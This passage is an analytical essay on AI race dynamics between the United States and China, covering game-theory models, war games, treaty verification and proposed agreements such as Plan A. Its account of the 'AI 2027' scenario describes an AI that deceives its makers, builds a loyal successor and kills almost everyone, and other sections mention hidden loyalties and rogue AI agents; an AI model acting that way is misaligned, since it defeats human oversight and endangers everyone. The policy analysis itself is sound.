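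The trap also doesn't prove that racing is irrational. Katzke and Futerman call the choice a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two values.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), so p only has to exceed 1/9. If racing alone were worth 9, p would have to exceed 1/2, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the winner is to keep control of what it builds.

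### Who would control the project?

Aschenbrenner trusted the state more than the companies because the state's checks on power have lasted for centuries. Courts can overrule officials, and generals can refuse illegal orders. By contrast, OpenAI's board was supposed to be able to restrain its chief executive, but when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, it had to take him back within five days.

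But some of these checks work only because the state needs many people to carry out its orders, as Aschenbrenner's point about dictators implies. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. A mature AI project might need only a few hundred, and they might have little power to stop it by refusing to work. If researchers become dispensable, a government could take over the companies more easily, but one of the main protections against misuse of that control would disappear.

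Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies, who decide whether to release a dangerous model, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A merged project would move decisions from several executives to one president. Private companies could also concentrate power dangerously, especially if one got far ahead, but while several remain close, none can easily impose its will on the rest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates an American national project as low-risk for misuse by terrorists and other outsiders, but high-risk for war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule. It rates today's light regulation as high-risk for misuse and loss of control, and medium-risk for war and lasting authoritarian rule.

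Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project would be wise, but proposes seven safeguards in case one happens. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Urgent warnings could use a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. Within a year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

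Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to approve or reject new training runs and any expansion of what the AI may do. Auditors and a separate risk team would check the managers' work. The plan would also limit how much AI could speed up its own development, and pay for research on verifying international agreements. A geopolitics division would track rivals' progress and prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

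Most of these safeguards would help more against accidents than against a president who wanted to misuse the project. An emergency channel to the White House would not help if the president were the one misusing it. A board would give little protection if the president could dismiss its members, and a plan to guard against insiders would be weaker if those insiders wrote it. The board would need members whom the president could not easily remove, and auditors who reported directly to Congress and the courts.

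Katzke and Futerman add that the AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as soldiers should when they receive an illegal order. Outsiders would have to inspect the training to make sure nobody had built in a secret loyalty. Congress put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946, a year after the first bombs fell. If Congress waited a year to act on superintelligence, the officials in charge of it might already be able to ignore Congress.

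## What have war games and scenario exercises found?

No US government has yet had to supervise a superintelligence or respond to a rival close to building one, so researchers ask people to play members of Congress or the president and record what they choose. In a war game, teams respond to each other's moves. In a tabletop exercise, a group talks through a crisis that the organisers describe. In a written scenario, the writers choose every move.

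Exercises like these are good at exposing mistakes that a planner working alone would miss. In September 1964, senior American officials, including McGeorge Bundy, took part in SIGMA II, a Pentagon game in which bombing North Vietnam failed to end the war in the South. About six months later, the United States began a long bombing campaign that also failed to end the war.

A handful of games is too few to estimate the probability of an outcome reliably. Even if a game had a 53 percent chance of ending in war, four runs in a row would all end peacefully about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). More runs would give a better estimate of how often the game ends in war, but not of how often a real crisis would, because players don't face real deaths or election losses.

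### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours, and players need no preparation. In many of them, 10 to 16 people play the cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator describes a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and asks the players what they would recommend. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again. Girven, one of the organisers, counted 52 sessions on nine scenarios by October 2025, or more than 1,400 player hours, and said the aim was "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

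One scenario, Robot Insurgency, explores the danger of blaming the wrong country for an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with 50 players: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. In the scenario, unknown attackers have hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, and that they have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

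The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they thought the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly do both. They also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them to act more aggressively.

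This is probably the most useful result in the series, because it identifies a point where a government could turn an accident into a war. It also suggests what governments could prepare. Players in every run wanted faster ways to trace an attack, and they listed steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. They were unsure whether the government could shut down only the riskiest machines, or even knew which machines those were.

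RAND ran another scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. Players first hear that China is spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company says it has already reached AGI and wants government support. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured an aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues found would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players probably arrived with these beliefs, so the exercise is better evidence of what people would argue about in a real meeting than of what they would decide.

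Players of Two Moonshots often proposed helping the companies with investment, looser energy rules and access to government data, some of it classified. This is closer to the partnership Aschenbrenner imagined than to a government seizure. But in the scenario the company asks for help, so the game doesn't test what officials would do if a company refused to cooperate, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

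In the Viral Uplift scenario, a virus designed with AI accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. Their most urgent request was for better biological surveillance and early warning. Their advice depended partly on whether it was more useful to restrict AI models or to go after the people likely to misuse them. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption, in which players had to plan for a possible collapse of public trust, the economy and control over the technology.

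*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had backed, for cyberattacks. Negotiation was too slow for the crisis, and the governments depended on the developer for information, as Australia did after the Medicare breach.

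RAND's sessions stop once the players have given their advice, so they can't end in a war or a treaty. They also have no opposing team to show how Beijing would interpret an American move. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A RAND group that recommended moving ships towards Taiwan as a precaution would never learn whether Beijing had misread the move in the same way.

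### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a game that dates from 2018, teams play against each other. Typically, four teams represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In the game, governments that fall behind sometimes resort to military action.

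*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games played over four years, totaling almost 200 hours. The evidence is three senior facilitators' observations, which a specialist interviewer collected. The facilitators thought that races made the simulated world less stable, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that unexpected crises could change the whole course of AI development. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

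So even players on opposing sides look for a deal, which is mildly encouraging. But a facilitator's memory is a poor substitute for a count of how many games ended in war, state control or agreement, because games that end in a nuclear strike are easier to remember than those that end in compromise.

Some of the results also come from the moderators. The simulation that TIME described was a session of this game, played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The players chose to ban chip exports, and the moderator decided that the ban raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The ruling is plausible, and RAND's researchers might well agree with it, but it was an assumption the players had to work with, so it isn't new evidence about China.

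### The AI Futures Project's exercise and *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise in which someone also plays the AIs and decides their goals. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 25 such exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

The tabletop exercise's starting assumptions vary between sessions. In some, the American government is much more alarmed about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be, and it leads an international agreement to pause. An agreement in such a session is weak evidence that real governments would make one. Results can also depend heavily on how boldly one person plays China.

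Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, then scrapped the first version and started again. They presented it as their best guess among many possible futures. They thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

In the story, the American government gradually takes control of OpenBrain without owning it. The Pentagon hires the company in late 2026. After Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, military and intelligence staff join its security team. The president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they fail because DeepCent's data centre has no outside connection. By May, OpenBrain's researchers need security clearances, and the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and some people sympathetic to AI safety. In August, officials draw up plans to take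 computing power from OpenBrain's American competitors under the Defense Production Act, and to bomb Chinese data centres if other measures fail.

In the scenario "AI 2027", a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that the newest AI from OpenBrain, a fictional company, appears to be working against its makers. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company executives to oversee the project. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs down when the staff protest. The committee then has to decide whether to stop using the AI while China is only a few months behind.

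The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on after some quick fixes. The AI designs a successor loyal to it, makes itself indispensable to the government and the army, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four to restrict the AI. Outside researchers discover that it has been lying, and the company goes back to an older model whose reasoning people can read. The president gives OpenBrain much of its competitors' computing power to preserve the American lead, and the company eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee.

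The United States and China make a deal in both endings instead of fighting a major war. Even the better ending leaves a handful of people with enormous power. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that recommends a course of action instead of predicting one, summarises the outcomes in the original forecast as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

By December 2026 events had caught up with only the first part of the story.

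| Step in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI doubles the pace of research at the leading company | By the end of 2026 | Close: the AI Futures Project infers from METR's findings that AI has raised Anthropic's pace 1.7 times |
| The Pentagon hires the leading company | Late 2026 | Early: it gave contracts to four companies in July 2025 |
| China's best models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Narrower: about three months for public models |
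| China pools its companies' research and gathers its chips at one protected site | From mid-2026 | No public sign of this |
| China steals the leading model's weights | February 2027 | Not yet due, and nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft |
| Security rules push out some foreign staff | May 2027 | Partly: Lutnick's letter briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models |
| Officials join a committee that oversees the company | October 2027 | Not yet due |

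The scenario has been most accurate about the speed of research, on which the rest of the story depends. It has been less accurate about politics. In the story, the US government grows steadily closer to one company that is well ahead of its American competitors, but three American companies are actually competing for the lead. The Pentagon has tried to remove one of them from its supply chain, and the Commerce Department cut off access to that company's best models for 18 days. American officials in the story first consider arms control in August 2027, but CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

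The two endings are identical until the committee votes, so nothing that has happened so far favours either one. A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. A story that needs ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, has about an 11 percent chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰).

### How the design shapes the result

People who attend an exercise on AGI are probably more likely than their colleagues to think AGI matters. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues deliberately invited officials from many agencies, but they chose some because they had already worked on AI or shown an interest in it. The groups also differed a great deal. One consisted of 11 current or former officials, while nine of the 12 players in another were junior analysts. With only four runs, it is hard to tell how much the choice of players affected the advice.

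The scenarios also start from rapid progress, so players in Two Moonshots can debate whether the company has really built AGI, but they can't spend five years watching AI improve slowly. Mazarr expects the transition to bring a long series of serious but separate dangers, such as a terrorist's attempt to make a pathogen or a cyberattack on a power grid, and thinks few of the deliberate attacks would come from another great power. A game based on that view would give players time to investigate each incident before the next. They might act more cautiously, or get used to the incidents and overlook an important one.

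Organisers may also share expectations about the outcome. One purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which is reasonable for a teaching tool but awkward for an experiment. At the AI Futures Project, the same small group makes the forecasts, runs the exercise and writes the scenarios. A session that resembles *AI 2027* is weak support for that scenario, because the ideas behind both come from the same people.

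Designers can also keep changing a game until something dramatic happens. In a wargame that War on the Rocks described in September 2026, AI models played two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. Both avoided war. This surprised the designers, so they gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides avoided war again. The designers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. Testing what makes players escalate is sensible, and this account includes the peaceful rounds. A reader told only about a violent final round of such a game would get a very different impression of how easily wars start.

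Organisers would learn more by running the same crisis for two similar groups and changing one assumption, such as how fast AI is improving. The 2023 exercise that CSIS described did this by varying what players knew about the rival's AI, but it involved only 29 people. AI players could solve the problem of small numbers by repeating a game hundreds of times at little cost. But the results would show how AI models behave in a crisis, and a president might behave quite differently unless he was relying on one of those models for advice.

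## Could rivals agree to hold back, or calm each other without an agreement?

Players of Intelligence Rising often reached agreements but had trouble making them last. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), uses a simple game to work out when two countries would want to hold back at all. Each country chooses either to develop AI at a normal pace or to accelerate and put less effort into safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount, c, because of the added danger of misuse, war or losing control of the AI.

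A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, both countries accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, neither country gains by breaking an agreement to hold back. But a race is also stable, because once one country accelerates, both lose c whether or not the other follows, and holding back would only lower the other's chance of being first.

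### How much fear, and how much trust

Suppose two states get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does. Now suppose that racing, by one state or both, has a probability q of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with −10. A lone racer can expect 4(1 − q) − 10q, or 4 − 14q. If q is above about 7 percent, this is less than 3, so a state does better by holding back if its rival does too. But if its rival races, the state can expect 1 − 11q by racing and −10q by holding back, so it does better by racing unless catastrophe is certain.

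When a state isn't sure what its rival will do, holding back is better only if the chance that the rival holds back is more than (1 − q)/(13q).

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | What a lone racer can expect | How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.3 | Racing is better even if it is certain |
| 10% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 31% |
| 50% | −3 | 8% |

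Greater fear makes up for a lack of trust only if both states are afraid. If China put the danger at 3 percent, it would race, and an American government that knew this would race too, even if its own estimate were 50 percent. Experts' estimates differ by at least this much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at everything.

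The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. If one racer creates a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and a second would raise it above 27 percent, a state does better to hold back even if its rival races.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat, so that a state can punish a cheat by racing from then on. This threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because the game ends once someone reaches AGI. As an invented example, suppose that racing alone is worth an extra 4 on average and that both states lose 1 in any race. In each year before AGI arrives, each state earns 1 if both hold back and 0.5 if both race, and a cheat earns 1.5 in the year before the other responds. By the paper's formula, restraint lasts only if the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is below one in three. An agreement is therefore easiest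 to keep when AGI seems far away, but governments also see the least need for one then.

### What inspectors could check

A state can't punish cheating it doesn't notice. Chips are the easiest part of AI to watch. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that frontier models need huge amounts of computing power, most of it in large data centres. It adds that governments can withhold chips but can't easily stop data and algorithms from spreading. Only a few companies design the best AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

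Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, since the same data centre can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. Some chips have security functions that could help record their use. Inspectors could also measure how much power the chips draw, or attach network taps, which copy the data passing between them. The engineering company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system with network taps on one rack of Nvidia chips. In such a system, inspectors rerun a sample of the work that the operator declared and compare the results with the recorded data.

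Sampling could work well inside a data centre that inspectors know about. If 1 percent of the work were secret training and inspectors reran 1,000 randomly chosen pieces, they would almost certainly catch some of it. Even if the secret share were only 0.1 percent, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching some (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But one rack is far from a working system for hundreds of data centres whose owners may try to deceive the inspectors.

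*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses two further difficulties. Inspections can expose a laboratory's secrets, and it is much harder to prove that something doesn't exist than that it does. China could show American inspectors everything in its declared data centres and still be unable to prove that it had no others.

Better algorithms are the hardest to control because researchers can develop them with few chips and carry them in their heads. If better algorithms kept halving, every eight months, the computing power that a model needs, a model that at first needed 64 times what a treaty allowed would fit under the limit four years later. A treaty that limited computing power would therefore have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research.

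### Three proposed agreements

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a worldwide halt to frontier AI development that might last decades. William MacAskill makes a milder proposal in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, published in January 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation. *AI 2040* presents a third proposal, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

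| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | What would happen to cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's halt | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Inspectors from a coalition led by the United States and China, plus each country's spies | Economic sanctions on countries that refuse to join, and action to suppress dangerous projects |
| MacAskill's convention | All frontier development for a month, then whatever new treaties say | Not settled | They lose their seat at the convention |
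| Plan A | How capable AI may become, with a ceiling that rises over time | American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centres | The other side destroys their data centres |

MIRI wants governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development quickly if they decide to. It doesn't ask them to stop now. Governments could use the switch first to deal with an emergency, then for a pause of months or years, and finally for a long moratorium. Someone who doubts that AI could escape human control might still want such a switch, for example to deal with terrorists.

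Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, turned the halt into a draft treaty. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Both limits are low, since training DeepSeek's R1, a model released for anyone to download in January 2025, took about four times the higher one. Existing models could keep running, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about four years to reach the higher limit, so a small hidden cluster would pose little threat until training methods improved.

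To slow that improvement, the treaty would also ban some AI research. Governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, but far more people work on AI, and much of what they do is useful and harmless. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead and many benefits of better AI. They think that it would work if governments adopted it today, but that the political will doesn't exist. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

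MacAskill's plan would require much less of governments. A panel of experts would announce that an intelligence explosion was about to begin, and the United States would keep an earlier promise to pause frontier development for a month. Countries that also paused, and didn't steal model weights, could send delegates to help draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy. The United States would probably still have the final say. In return, it would face less risk of theft or attack at the most dangerous moment.

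A month is very little time for so many treaties. The conference that completed the United Nations Charter in 1945 lasted two months and started from a draft the great powers had already negotiated. MacAskill expects governments to do much of the drafting in advance, as the founders of new countries often do with constitutions. He concedes that the plan works only if the leader is well over a month ahead and the explosion takes months or years. The experts might also disagree about whether the moment had come, since even METR could not measure Anthropic's acceleration precisely.

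### Plan A

Under Plan A, the two countries would first work together to find the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that both can audit. Each country would still regulate its own companies. Laboratories would have to publish their research methods, or "everything but the model weights", as Daniel Kokotajlo puts it in Axios' *First look* (2026). The limit on AI's capabilities would then rise gradually until the mid-2030s, when development would pause at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs would work on making superintelligence safe.

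The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project with the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). (Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also wrote some of the plan.) The second estimate is more doubtful. For every ten million existing chips, 150,000 would stay hidden, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000. A hidden project would also benefit from published research. It would have far fewer chips than the legal projects, but nobody knows how much it could achieve through better software alone, so the shortage might not hold it back for a decade.

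The plan has a time limit for this reason and because agreements between rivals often don't last. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after less than three years. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026.

Kokotajlo thinks China might agree because it is behind and the deal would put it level with the United States. He also thinks the United States has a reason to agree which didn't apply to nuclear weapons. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he points out that a country's own bombs are very unlikely to turn on it and a president can't use them to become a dictator, whereas superintelligence could turn on its own country or make a president a dictator. In the race game, c is therefore much larger for AI than it was for the bomb,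 but this only helps if the leaders of both countries believe it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each side would monitor the other, but not how they would make decisions together. For example, the two governments would have to agree each year on how far to raise the ceiling, and the country whose companies were doing better would probably want to raise it faster.

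The plan's authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance that it or something like it will happen. Even if governments carried it out, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

### Would anyone punish a cheat?

Under Plan A, the United States would build almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular coded messages from the other country. If either side cheated, the other could destroy its data centres. This resembles MAIM, except that both sides would agree on the rules and deliberately make themselves vulnerable.

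Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal broke down, the two countries would be in more danger than if they had never made it. Plan A holds back software but lets the number of chips grow, so the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

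The threat of having its data centres destroyed is supposed to stop a country from cheating, but carrying out that threat would be very damaging for both sides. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would probably destroy China's in return, and by 2040 much of both economies would depend on them. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike, but here it would discourage China from punishing the cheating, because the punishment would be the first attack. A president might also spend several days deciding what to do, and by then it could be too late.

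Forethought suggests letting AI systems carry out the punishment without human approval, which would make the threat more believable but could turn a false alarm into a disaster. A better suggestion is to freeze the number of chips at first and let software improve slowly. If this proved unsafe, the two countries could build more chips later, whereas it would be very hard to destroy chips that their economies had come to rely on. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and some safety researchers expect software progress to produce models whose reasoning people can't read.

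The argument about a faster explosion is strongest for people who think the present course is fairly safe. If a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a danger. But someone who already expects a race to end in extinction has little to lose by making a possible race faster.

### Steps that one country can take alone

Even without a treaty, the United States could also try to make China less afraid. Mazarr calls his version of this "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States would promise not to attack China's AI industry, protect its own, and keep investing in AI so that it didn't fall far behind. It would gather better intelligence on Chinese progress and on AI accidents, so that it could tell who was responsible for an attack. It would also prepare hospitals, power grids and other services to keep working through a disruption. Mazarr wants the two countries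 to work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon.

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy has a similar aim. It adds work on defences against new weapons that a rival might develop with AI, so that a Chinese breakthrough would not leave the United States helpless.

Most of these measures would be worth having even if AI progressed slowly, and none depends on trusting China. But they would mainly make the United States safer. A Chinese leader who feared American superintelligence would want to know what the United States intended to do with its lead, and would not be much reassured that American data centres were well protected.

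### Can a promise not to exploit a lead be believed?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They see two obstacles. The first is an extreme form of the commitment problem, since any penalty for breaking a promise that looks large today might seem trivial to a country with superintelligence. The second is that intentions change. Even if Chinese leaders trusted the current president, a new one will take office in January 2029, and great power might change the aims of whoever held it.

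Because of these obstacles, most of the usual ways for states to show good faith don't work. A government can stake its reputation on a public promise, but voters might not mind if it broke a promise to a rival, and a dominant country would have little need for a good reputation abroad. Spending money to prove peaceful intentions doesn't work either. An aggressive government would spend just as much, because it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is strong enough.

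A more promising option is for the United States to make a deposit that it would lose only if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. Americans could use the chips over the internet, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rival. Chips would probably work better than money, because a fixed sum would matter less as the economy grew. A deposit of $1 trillion is now about 3 percent of annual US output, but would be 0.3 percent if AI made the economy ten times larger. The guarantee could still fail if the United States were able to capture the chips at the same moment as it attacked.

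Plan A's data centres in Mongolia would serve the same purpose. This approach conflicts with Mazarr's advice to disperse and defend data centres, because the chips can guarantee good behaviour only if someone else can destroy them. A government could protect some of its chips and expose others, but this would work only if its rival believed that the exposed ones mattered.

The strongest form of reassurance would be to make an attack impossible. The United States could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or train its AI to refuse to help conquer another country. But developers can't yet train a model to refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that no version without this training existed. An AI with such limits might also help build a successor without them, and even a harmless AI could produce a new weapon through ordinary scientific research.

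Several of the more modest proposals concern American law and institutions. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, including a covert one, and more members could be told about secret weapons programmes. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. But the recent record would not reassure a foreign government. The Trump administration said it didn't need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude also suggests that it would resist an AI that could refuse to take part in an attack.

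Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but easier if they are unsure. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 30 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40 percent chance that it would use it against China. Multiplying these gives a 6 percent chance of disaster. If disaster counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss from waiting is 6, so a preventive attack that was certain to succeed with a loss of 5 would be the better choice. Measures that halved the chance of the United States using its advantage against China to 20 percent would reduce the expected loss from waiting to 3, and waiting would become the better choice. If Chinese leaders were certain that the United States would get the advantage, the same measures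 would only reduce the expected loss from 40 to 20, and the leaders would still attack.

An imperfect promise could prevent a war while the future is uncertain, but lose its effect as an intelligence explosion becomes obvious. It might still gain enough time for China to catch up or for the two countries to negotiate. Timing also matters, because if the United States suddenly announced strict rules for AI-designed weapons, China might conclude that the United States was about to have such weapons.

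### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for dealing with incidents. Both are useful first steps, much as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was in 1963, though neither limits what anyone may build.

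An incident channel would be most useful when officials don't know who is responsible for an attack. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, a quick, honest message from Beijing might have helped players decide whether to treat China as an attacker or a partner. But such a message could be a lie, so the channel would work better if the two countries had already agreed on what evidence to share, such as records of where an AI agent had been running.

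If a company kept an accident like the Medicare breach from its own government, that government could not report it through the channel. Laws requiring companies to report incidents quickly would therefore make the channel more useful.

Calls between rivals in a crisis also help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Chinese leaders have at times treated such contacts as a favour they can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when the contacts matter most.

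Kokotajlo thinks a serious agreement would need much closer contact than occasional summits. He compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate without much trust. But a common enemy had already attacked both countries, and governments do not yet see AI that way.

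### The laboratories' own proposals

Companies could slow down sooner than governments could agree on a treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

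The training delay probably has little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, published in December, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the delayed model can start from better methods. Other companies also don't have to wait. The delay is more useful as a signal that a leading company is willing to give something up, and rivals can partly verify the delay by watching when the next model appears.

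On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

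Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published the company's figures and offered to work together. But he argued that perplexity is easy to manipulate and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Similarly, companies can improve a model in ways that MIRI's limit on training operations doesn't count, and a limit on any single number would probably encourage progress that the number doesn't measure.

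The companies face the same strategic problem as the two countries, but with some advantages. There are only a few leading American laboratories, their staff know one another, and one government can inspect them all. A promise between them would be much easier to enforce if Congress made it law. Without government approval, an agreement among competitors to hold back their products might violate American antitrust law.

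An American slowdown could let China catch up, and six weeks is nearly half of the three-month gap between the two countries' best public models. Kokotajlo doubts that China would gain that much, because its companies depend heavily on following American progress and would slow down too. He now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. The United States would lose relatively little of its lead at first, since Chinese companies would have fewer new ideas to copy. The losses would grow as those companies caught up, and by then the United States would need either China's agreement or a reason to believe that China was also afraid.
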